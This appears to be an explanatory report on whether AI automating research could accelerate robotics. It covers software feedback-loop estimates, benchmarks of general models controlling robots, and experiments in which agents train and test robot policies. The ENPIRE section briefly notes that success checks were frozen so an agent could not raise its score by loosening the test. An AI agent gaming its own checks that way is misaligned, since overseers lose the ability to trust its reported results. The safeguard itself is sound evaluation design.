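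For AI itself, the best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and progress by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. It estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning and scheduling), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

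All these figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4, to allow for kinds of progress that efficiency measurements miss. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which AI does the research but nobody adds chips.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, sets out such adjustments one at a time.

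| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for their final figure, and several steps in their estimate are educated guesses. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so they use 2.

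Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch, they estimate r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of AI software improved about threefold. That puts r just below 1. If AI multiplied the researchers but not the chips, r would drop to about a third of its estimated value, because researchers carry only a third of the weight. All of their estimates would then fall below 1.

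Davidson and Houlden differ from Ho and Whitfill less over chips than it first seems. Davidson and Houlden's two reductions for fixed hardware cut their estimate of r from 4 to 1.7. The bigger difference is in their earlier steps, which raise r from 1.4 to 4, mostly because smarter AI is worth more than a larger number of equally smart copies. Ho and Whitfill think that counting intelligence properly could push r either way, because extra intelligence may be worth a lot in research, but intelligence has also probably grown more slowly than efficiency.

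They also criticise the measures of effort. Language models use important ideas from computer vision, so counting only language researchers leaves out some of the people who did the work. The equation may also fail under sudden changes, since it sets no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell bases his objection on this point, because the usual inference from past growth rates assumes that AI researchers could work in parallel as easily as the slowly growing human workforce did.

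Ho and Whitfill want to replace some of this statistical work with experiments, such as giving randomly chosen research teams different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Until someone does that, the evidence is consistent with either a feedback loop that keeps accelerating AI software progress or one that dies out.

### Three feedback loops

Software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three loops and estimates the chance that each would be strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself:

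- **Software.** AI designs better AI programs. The authors put r at around 1, possibly slightly higher, and the chance of acceleration at about 50%.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips. For AI chips, r was about 5 between 2006 and 2022. The authors reduce this to 3 because some of the inputs are equipment and materials, then roughly double it to about 6 because better chips also allow smarter models, then lower it to about 4 because easy improvements run out. They put the chance of acceleration at about 65%.
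- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chips. Twice as many robots could build twice as many factories, so r is about 1 even if the technology stands still, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher. The authors put the chance at about 80%.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combine the loops by adding up each loop's value of r. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. They call these estimates very rough and exclude regulation and other human obstacles. The values of r also rise and fall together, because all three loops are weaker if extra intelligence helps less with research than the authors expect.

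Of chip software, design and production, robots directly affect only production, which involves physical labour. Once robots helped to build the chips that AI runs on, better robots would lead to more AI research, so research effort in robotics would depend partly on progress in robotics itself. But this feedback requires many working robots, whereas chip software and design can improve while robots are still poor.

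Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the idea to a network of fields, where discoveries in one field make research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, and most of the uncertainty about robotics is about whether it will.

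### What r might be for robotics

None of these works estimates r for robotics, and there seems to be no published estimate, partly because robotics has no agreed measure of $A$. Chip makers can count transistors, and AI researchers can measure how much computing a fixed test score requires. A robot arm might improve by dropping fewer cups, working faster, costing less or going longer without repairs, and a company can improve one of these while making another worse.

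Effort is also hard to measure, because much of the recent progress in robot policies came from methods developed for language and images. If that outside work grew faster than robotics research, a study that counted only roboticists would overestimate r.

Most technologies have steeper diminishing returns than AI software, which is a reason to expect a lower r for motors, joints and hands than for robot policies. The table applies three values of r to the same changes in effort.

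| Value of r | Where it comes from | Lasting gain from a one-off tenfold rise in effort | Yearly growth if effort grows 2.5 times a year | Yearly growth if effort grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | The whole economy | 2.1 times | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | The worked example | 3.2 times | 58% | 2% |
| 1.4 | Image recognition | 25 times | 260% | 5.6% |

Faster growth in research effort means faster progress in every row, so a low r would not imply that automated research does nothing for robots. But with a low r, robots would get a third better each year instead of more than tripling.

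### What past growth can show

The best evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared research effort with results in various industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose while research productivity fell sharply. Chips are the best-known example. Engineers kept doubling the density of transistors about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

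The 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about twenty times over roughly the same four decades, so r for chips was close to 5. Research became far less productive, but r was still high because density grew so much faster than effort. In the equation, β was well above zero but well below λ. Some people read the 18-fold rise as evidence against any intelligence explosion, but the high r makes it weaker evidence than it first appears.

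Bloom and colleagues' data cover human researchers with growing budgets and increasingly expensive factories, so the data can't show what would happen if thinking became abundant while the factories stayed the same. The data do suggest that progress slows in a field that keeps getting harder if research effort doesn't grow. This means some of the extra AI effort in robotics would go into maintaining the current pace.

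A much longer record points towards acceleration. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list how long the human population took to double:

| Starting year | Population | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 |

One explanation is a feedback loop similar to AI improving AI. More people had more ideas about farming, better farming fed more people, and those people had more ideas. Over the long run, doubling the population more than doubled output, so r was above 1.

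In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world output. He found that hunting, farming and industry each grew about a hundred times faster than the mode before. He thought this weakly suggested that another mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) instead fitted a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to about 12,000 years of world output. Its median projection reached infinite output in 2047, which Roodman did not take literally.

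Both arguments show that growth rates are not fixed and that a large acceleration would have precedents, but neither is much help in predicting when the next one will come. Hanson had only two transitions to extrapolate from, and for most of the period that both men studied, the output figures are guesses based largely on population. Growth in those records also reflects trade, coal, disease and conquest as well as research, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of extra research effort.

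Growth has not accelerated in recent decades. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, and world output has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the years before. In the United States, output per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for more than a century, even as research effort multiplied. The equation behaves this way when research effort is set outside it and r is below 1.

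People who expect an explosion reply that as families became richer they had fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra researchers. AI could restore that link, because a company can turn revenue into chips and chips into more AI researchers within months. If that is right, steady growth since the mid-20th century reflects a shortage of researchers that automation would remove.

The evidence from past automation of research is harder to dismiss. Since 1950, computers have replaced rooms full of people doing calculations, and software has drawn engineering plans and searched libraries, yet growth in the wider economy has not visibly accelerated. Growth might have been slower without these tools, and the bottleneck formula can explain their modest effect, since people still did the rest of the work. This record is a good reason not to expect much from AI that only helps with some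 tasks in robotics. It is much weaker evidence about AI that could do all of the thinking, because no field has yet had researchers whose numbers could double in a year.

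## Whether better general AI models make better robots

The argument's third premise, that better general-purpose AI makes robots better, is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers have been connecting language models to robots since at least 2022, but for most of that time the newest model made little difference to the best robots. In an essay published on 17 August 2026, Michael argued that this was still true and called robotics "only weakly coupled" to frontier models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was much better at moving robot arms than any earlier general model.

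### Why a better chatbot seldom meant a better robot

Michael bases his claim on how companies build robot policies. Many advanced policies contain a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. When someone asks the robot to pick up a cup, this model interprets the instruction and finds the cup. Other parts, trained on robot data, plan and control the movement. The vision-language models are small. The start-up Physical Intelligence built its policy π0 on an open model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the humanoid maker Figure used one with 7 billion for its policy Helix. Once the model can reliably find the cup, replacing it with one that is better at law or mathematics doesn't help the arm grasp it. Michael says robotics companies borrow methods from language models, such as training on ever more data, but mostly scale up their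 own models on their own data.

Speed is another reason to keep the models small. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Google's RT-2, the first VLA, came in sizes from 5 to 55 billion parameters. The largest version was the most capable, but it needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. The largest VLAs in wide use today have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for Astra are in the trillions.

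RT-2 is some evidence against the view that small models are enough, because a larger general model made a better robot and developers gave up that gain for speed. But AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5, the successor to π0, by 60% and that the model's score on one benchmark rose from 20.5% to 30.8%. These are the company's own figures, and both scores are low. Small models are probably enough for moving boxes and folding packages, which take little planning, but are less likely to be enough for a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

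Companies that specialise in robot models are also improving them without help from frontier models. The start-up Generalist says its GEN-1.5 model completed around 60% of simple tasks after a 3- to 12-second demonstration, according to *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Its chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding Robots that people had worried that all the ability to generalise came from the language model, with only a thin layer of robot training on top. He thinks GEN-1.5 shows that physical data contribute a great deal. Michael concedes that this approach might produce human-level robots first, in which case it would hardly matter whether frontier models could help.

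### What could tighten the connection

Michael describes several ways frontier models could link progress in robotics more closely to progress in general AI, besides building simulators good enough to replace most teleoperation data. They might help robots learn from the enormous stock of existing video. A film of someone opening a jar doesn't record which commands would make a robot do the same, so companies still mix video with teleoperation data. A strong enough model might infer the missing commands. Figure has trained a robot in one skill, navigation, using only video filmed from a person's point of view. But the robot's motion control came from teleoperation and simulation, and Figure seems to have collected the video for this purpose rather than using existing video. Frontier models might also invent better network designs or ways of training.

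In all of these cases the general model does a researcher's work. In Michael's remaining route, the general model controls the robot. She thinks a model might one day handle every movement itself, but would more likely start by making the larger decisions and calling a VLA for the movements.

### How a general model can drive a robot

Suppose a robot is told to "put the plate on the stove". With direct control, the model takes a camera image and outputs numbers for one small movement, such as a few centimetres to the left, or a torque for each motor. It then gets a new image and repeats this, perhaps a hundred times before the plate is on the stove.

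The model can instead write a control program that reads the sensors and sends the commands. The program can run hundreds of times a second without the model, but it can only deal with events the model wrote it to handle. A model can also train a policy: it writes the reward function, chooses the settings, runs reinforcement learning in a simulator and uses the resulting network to control the robot.

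The last option is for the general model to supervise an already trained policy. The VLA proposes a movement, and the general model accepts, changes or replaces it. With a legged robot, the general model might set the walking speed and direction while the trained policy moves the legs.

Slow commands are a bigger problem for legged robots than for arms bolted to a table. *Claude plays robotics*, a study by Berman and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The general models in the study managed 0.2 to 0.4, so they would have to be 200 to 400 times faster. An arm doesn't fall over while it waits for the next command, so the delay mostly makes its tasks take longer.

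### What Anthropic found in July 2026

Berman and colleagues compared twelve general models from five companies, using all four methods. For legged robots, they paused the simulator while each model computed its response, to measure what it could do without delay. For the arm, they tested each model five times on each of 40 kitchen tasks. The models received images and force readings but not the objects' positions.

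Under direct control, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the arm tasks, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to reach the right object and grasp it. Much of the difficulty was in judging position. When Berman and colleagues added a cursor that a model could point at something to learn its distance, Mythos Preview's success rate on a ten-task subset rose from 6% to 32%. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

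Legged robots were harder. No model got a fallen humanoid to its feet, despite the pauses. Several wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced throughout a test lasting nearly two seconds. When the models had four hours and a graphics chip to train a walking or standing policy, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the most competent policies. On simpler problems, such as balancing a pendulum, most models did better by writing a program than by training a policy.

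Every model completed far more arm tasks by supervising MolmoAct, a trained VLA policy whose proposals it could accept or correct, than by controlling the arm directly. But every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, which had a success rate of 86% in Understanding Robots. Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, fell further below MolmoAct than two older Claude models did, because it overruled good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, several models did better by supervising it, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

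Tests on a physical four-legged robot mostly exposed the models' poor spatial judgement, though there were too few tests for statistical analysis. No model could guide the robot once around the office corridors. While searching for a table, one model sent the robot charging at the table's reflection in a glass door until the researchers stopped it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones in this study, so the 5.5% is out of date. The more lasting finding is that the same model can seem useless or useful depending on how researchers connect it to the robot.

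Experiments in which a model writes programs also show how much its connection to the robot matters. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write scripts for simulated arms and gave it the exact position of every object. It solved 84.9% of the tasks in LIBERO, the benchmark that Berman and colleagues adapted for their arm tests, and 85.7% and 96% in two other benchmarks. The tasks and rules differed from Anthropic's, and the agent could keep trying until a script worked, so these figures measure how often it eventually found a solution. With at most ten tries per task, it solved 70.6% in LIBERO. It never succeeded in inserting a peg, which takes sub-centimetre precision. General models evidently had less trouble planning movements than seeing and reacting.

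Programs can also remove much of the delay. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system in which agents write several candidate programs and another agent combines them. It matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. But one attempt could take up to 66 calls to a language model, according to *Robotics Harness Optimization*, and without repeated corrections the success rate fell from about 68% to 24%. The method in *Robotics Harness Optimization* makes the corrections in advance and then freezes the program, which succeeded 70% of the time. However, the program is not rewritten if the robot meets something new.

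### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes Robocurve as a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks. The company tested Astra on physical robot arms soon after the model's release. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate for putting a block into a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. World Journal's *DeepSeek考慮入局「實體AI」 梁文鋒密集接觸相關創業者* reports 40% for the later Claude Fable 5.1, apparently on the same task. Earlier general models had mostly passed high-level instructions to a separate robot model, but Astra itself chose the positions the gripper should move to.

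One task with one block is weak evidence about robots in general. A broader test is RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks from several universities, where Astra briefly ranked first, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number but did badly at tasks that need precise movement, while the specialised models showed the opposite pattern. A couple more precision tasks in the set could have put another model first.

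The clearest evidence that better general models make better robot controllers comes from a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine general models wrote code to direct the same simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested in changed scenes. Scores are out of 100 and include partial credit.

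| Model line | Earlier version | Later version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) | 24.9 |
| GPT Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) | 20.6 |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) | 28.4 |

The robot, its balance controller and the tasks were the same for every model, so the gains must come from the general models. GPT-6 Astra's successor was tested less than three months after Astra's release. But the gains were uneven. All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, while none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

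The software connecting AI models to robots has improved along with the models. Robocurve used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to develop new control tools for Astra, which let it change the arm's speed and send several commands at once. With these tools and no change to the model itself, Astra stood three bottles upright using physical arms in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5 of 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of AI processing fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Testing each new model with the same old controls may therefore understate what it can do, and a sudden improvement in a demonstration may be due in large part to better controls.

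Even with better controls, four minutes for three bottles is slow. In a Robocurve test, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, while a specialised model took seven seconds. Success rates don't measure this difference in speed. PhAIL, a test of robots moving items from one bin to another, is more useful to a warehouse manager because it reports units per hour and the mean time between failures (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra's robot control is "currently" not very useful, although it had shocked people in the field.

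### A puppeteer in the cloud

Four days after Astra's release, Isola argued in *Robot-Use Agents* that people should take this kind of control seriously. Researchers had long objected that language models respond too slowly, have poor spatial intelligence, and don't understand cause and effect in the physical world well enough. Isola thinks all three objections are starting to matter less with models such as Fable and Astra.

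His main point is that robots could get the benefit quickly. Most robot intelligence today runs on the machine itself, and engineers adapt it to each type of robot, so every deployment is a deliberate and expensive project. A general model in a data centre can control a factory arm one day and a car the next. The robot's maker would only need a software update that lets the model receive sensor data and send back commands. Such control could be worth having even where a dedicated system would perform better.

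For example, a university might own an arm that it uses two days a week because nobody has time to program it for small jobs. It would gain from a cloud model that sorted samples slowly at night, even though a specialised policy would be faster. A car factory that runs one job all year would gain nothing. Direct control therefore looks most valuable for rare and varied jobs, where nobody would pay for a policy. Waddle Labs, a start-up, is trying to serve such jobs by letting agents either write control code or call small VLAs. Isola cites its demonstration as a sign of change, though Michael said she didn't know how well the approach worked in practice.

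The delays come from slow internet connections as well as slow thinking. Isola also worries that a puppeteer may be less reliable than established systems, which matters most where a mistake could injure someone. He suspects that both the delays and the reliability problem can be overcome, and adds in a note that hackers might exploit the internet connection. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that robots would probably still need a small local model in case the connection failed. Michael's small models would then stay in place, with a frontier model making the plans.

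### General AI companies move into robotics

In late 2026 the companies that build general models began to treat robots as part of their own work. Google DeepMind started earlier, and by November 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted to make its Gemini model a sort of operating system for robots, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025). A year later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Tsui and colleagues describe an earlier Gemini Robotics system as a general vision-language model paired with a smaller one that produces the movements. Such a system can benefit from a better Gemini, but it still needs training on robot data.

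Chinese companies followed. The Standard's *DeepSeek invests 140.8 million yuan in Unitree's Shanghai IPO* reports that DeepSeek, best known for its language models, agreed to develop models for humanoids with the robot maker Unitree. By early December, DeepSeek and its rival MiniMax were advertising for researchers in robot AI. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has a small robotics team and, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies*, prefers candidates who have worked with real robots to specialists in language models. World Journal reports that observers see pressure from GPT-6 as one of DeepSeek's main motives.

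These moves make a tighter connection between general models and robots more likely, since the same companies will now train both. They also suggest the companies don't expect better language models to produce robot skill automatically, since they would otherwise have little need for people who can run physical robots and collect data from them. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October that GPT-6 had already helped with breakthroughs in planning and navigation, according to Delo.ua's *Китайские компании DeepSeek и Moonshot разрабатывают физический ИИ для роботов*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Planning and navigation are also where Astra did best in the benchmarks.

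### Which robots gain

The third premise holds in its control form, meaning that the same robot usually does more with a better general model. Anthropic's tests showed this trend across several generations, and the Artificial Analysis scores put it beyond reasonable doubt for simulated tasks. But the best available robot doesn't necessarily improve with each release. If MolmoAct completes 86% of a set of tasks and a general model completes 5.5%, the general model could become ten times better, at 55%, and MolmoAct would still be the better choice for those tasks. Users benefit only when the general model overtakes the specialised one or takes on jobs that the specialised one can't do.

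By December 2026, general models had begun to overtake specialised ones at tasks that mainly need understanding, but not at precise or fast work. Michael's weak coupling is therefore still a fair description of robots that do one job quickly, such as moving boxes, but no longer of robots that must interpret an unusual request. A factory would notice a change when a general model matched a VLA in units per hour, and published results are far from that.

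The evidence is also limited to software for existing robot bodies. The palm-squeezing humanoid hardly used its three-fingered hands, so better control might get more out of the same hardware, but a better model can't add the sense of touch its hands lack. The comparisons also don't cover the other half of the premise, that general models do a robotics researcher's work. If an AI agent trains a policy once, that policy can run thousands of times on a small chip without calling the agent again, and Astra's delays and cost per attempt would then not matter.

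## Experiments in which AI agents do robotics research

AI could also speed up robotics by doing researchers' work, regardless of what controls the finished robot. AI agents did parts of that work in four sets of experiments between August 2025 and November 2026. In Project Fetch, an agent connected to an unfamiliar robot and programmed it. In ENPIRE and SEAR, agents improved policies on physical robot arms, and in RoboBuilder they designed whole robots.

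### The loop

Much of the work on a robot policy is repeating the same steps. To get an arm to push a pin into a hole, for example, a researcher puts the pin back at its starting point, runs the current policy and checks whether the pin went in. If it didn't, she works out why, changes the code or the training, and tries again.

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) attributes AI agents' skill as engineers to a similar loop in programming, in which an agent writes code, runs a test, reads the error and tries again. A software test takes seconds and gives an exact answer. When a robot drops a pin, the pin stays there until someone picks it up, and no error message appears if the pin goes in crooked. An agent can't work alone with a robot until somebody has built a way to reset the scene and check the result.

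Both are easy in a simulator, so agents can already run long stretches of the loop there. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents turned written instructions, such as "make the humanoid walk forward without falling", into a reward function, a simulated environment and a trained policy. In *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model searched for body shapes for simulated soft robots and wrote down a design rule whenever a shape worked or failed. On average, it matched the best result of a standard search method about 1.7 times as fast. The sim-to-real gap makes such results hard to interpret, and the four main experiments all used physical robots.

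### Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a day in a warehouse to make a four-legged robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. They steered it first with the maker's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally had to make it find and fetch the ball with nobody steering. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team's robot fetched the ball unaided.

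Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and some online advice is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and struggled until the organisers gave it a hint. However, that team wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude, which produced about nine times as much code and spent some of the day on side projects.

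At the time, Anthropic's best model could not even connect to the robot on its own. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy repeated five of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7 (*Project Fetch*, 2026). A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task, but the model otherwise worked alone. Its times are averages of three trials.

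| | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

The model was about 38 times as fast as one team and 19 times as fast as the other. These ratios are weak evidence of how much AI could speed up robotics research, because the volunteers were beginners. A roboticist who had used the same robot before would have skipped most of the hours the volunteers spent working out how to connect to it. The tasks also had known solutions, and nobody had to train a policy for the legs.

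The model failed at the part that needed the most experimentation. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the grass, but its program did not correct the ball's course well enough to get it there. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do the same with more time and better tools.

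The repeat does show that an agent can now do much of the preparatory work for a new robot in minutes. Laboratories have to connect to the sensors and write basic controls for every new robot they buy. Automating this saves a few days at most in a project that lasts months. Anthropic's models improved at this work without any special effort to make them better at robotics, so the next models may well be better at it too.

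### ENPIRE

ENPIRE, which Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley released in June 2026, covers the whole loop. It has eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer and a coding agent. The software has four modules:

- **Environment** resets the scene and checks whether an attempt succeeded.
- **Policy improvement** starts training or changes the control program.
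- **Rollout** runs the policy on one or more robots.
- **Evolution** is where the agents read logs, look up published research and rewrite the training code.

People help to build the environment module. For each task they record a few minutes of successes and failures, and an agent writes a program that tells the two apart. To check a zip tie, the program uses two camera views to see whether the strap has passed through the head, which takes less than 150 milliseconds. For pins it combines the camera image with the gripper's height and the force on it. Agents also write the reset routines and revise them after people assess them. The environment module then stays fixed, so an agent can't raise its score later by loosening the test. The grippers limit their own force, so a bad attempt stalls instead of breaking something when nobody is watching.

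After that, the agents work without people. Their goal for pin insertion, set in the prompt, is 50 successes in a row. Each agent starts from the same code, tests its own ideas on its own robot and adopts ideas that worked for other agents. In one pin insertion run, the agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few accounted for most of the improvement. The best one changed the reinforcement learning to keep the policy close to the demonstrations, which added 10.8 percentage points to the team's average success rate. Later adjustments to the training settings and the motor control added about one point each.

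The agents reached 99% success at pushing a T-shaped block into position (a standard test called Push-T), putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, but the policy was allowed up to eight tries in each test. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of tries would pass 99% of tests. The tries aren't independent, because the policy can react to its last failure. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes matters in real use, but a factory would also want to know how many tries each pin took.

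Eight stations were more than twice as fast as one, but the AI processing needed for a successful policy grew much more than the time fell. On the pin task, the agents reached 100% sooner than an earlier method, developed by some of the same researchers, in which a person helps during training. This is the closest ENPIRE comes to a direct comparison between agents and people, but it covers only one task and doesn't seem to count the time people spent helping to build the reset and checking tools.

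The loop was much easier in simulation, where two of the three coding agents solved Push-T within about two hours and the third took twice as long. Only one of them solved the task on the physical robot. Friction and the movement of the block vary between real attempts, so it is harder to tell whether a change to the program helped. The researchers then encouraged the agents to combine hand-written programs with trained networks, and gave them more robots to test ideas under varied conditions.

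### Learning, or just trying more often?

If an agent writes 20 programs and keeps the best one, its success rate will rise even if it has learned nothing. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate this effect from learning. The researchers, who work at the AI company Luma AI, tested seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, using more than four years of total agent running time. An agent can write a program that then runs the robot without it, control the robot live, or act as a researcher who trains a VLA. The agent keeps a library of code and notes between tasks.

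Wang and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts by comparing one long session with the best of three sessions, each a third as long. They also ran the same tasks without the library to measure what it added. They ran most simulated experiments three times because luck strongly affected the results. Two runs of one DeepSeek model with the same set-up differed by 20.9 percentage points. A separate program graded the finished policies from starting positions the agents had not seen.

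More attempts explained some of the improvement, but their effect depended on how long a model needed for its first success. In RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol typically first succeeded after 21 minutes, so it scored slightly higher with three 40-minute sessions (48.5%) than with one two-hour session (46.9%). Kimi K3 typically needed 88 minutes, and it scored only 6.4% with three short sessions, compared with 30.1% in one long session.

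The library helped most when a model already succeeded some of the time. It added 12 points on average when the model scored between 30% and 80% without it, and three points or less otherwise. The library's contents also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% in RoboLab without a library, 42.4% with its own library and 60.6% with one by Claude Opus 5. One model's experience can therefore make another model better at robotics, so a laboratory could build up knowledge over several generations of AI.

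Libraries also preserve mistakes. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly, and calibrated the program on only 16 attempts. The program reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. Opus 5 recorded the program's results as fact, and later sessions relied on them. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

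The simulated scores probably overstate what the agents could do with physical robots. Agents often read the exact shapes of objects from the simulator's files, which the rules allowed. Opus 5 read such files in 1,533 of its 1,743 RoboLab runs.

### What transferred

The table shows how well Opus 5's policies did as the tests moved further from what the agent had practised.

| Test | Program the agent wrote | VLA the agent trained |
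|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks from new starting positions | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| The same tasks with changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| New tasks in a different simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

The agent could practise in the new scenes but did not know what the new tasks would be. General routines for gripping and moving transferred best. Opus 5 once had to pick up a bowl that was too wide for the gripper, so it wrote a routine for pinching the rim, and 66 later programs used that routine. Solutions to one specific task rarely helped with another.

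To train a VLA, an agent recorded its own programs performing the tasks, so nobody had to operate the robot to provide demonstrations. It then trained the existing model π0.5 on the recordings and decided what to try next. The VLAs did nearly as well as the programs on two large sets of household tasks (94.0% against 94.4%, and 90.6% against 91.8%), but much worse in RoboLab (47.2% against 68.0%) and on a set of seven simpler tasks (61.0% against 97.1%).

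The number of demonstrations explains much of the gap. In RoboLab, the VLAs succeeded 20.8% of the time on tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% on tasks with at least 300. The VLA did better than the program it had learned from on only 15 of 305 tasks. This method transfers a skill the agent already has to a policy that can tolerate more variation, but it seldom produces a new skill.

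When the camera was moved, the VLAs still succeeded 69% of the time, while the programs' success rate fell to 9% because they locate objects by assuming the camera is in a fixed position. The programs still succeeded about 90% of the time under other hardware faults.

### Practice on physical arms

In the physical tests, agents controlled a pair of robot arms that had to put a banana in a bowl, push the T-shaped block, stand up a cup, stack cubes and spell "SEAR" with lettered cubes. Each agent had up to 12 hours to practise each task and also had to learn to reset the scene. A person then set up ten new scenes per task to test the finished programs. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.2%, GPT-6 Astra 41.4% and Opus 5 35.6%.

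GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% when it controlled the arms live, much better than when it wrote a program to do the tasks. It requested about one new image for each arm movement, and in at least nine of its 25 test attempts it used one to notice and correct a mistake. Fable 5.1 scored 66.4% live, close to its earlier score, because it wrote scripts that issued 99% of its commands during practice.

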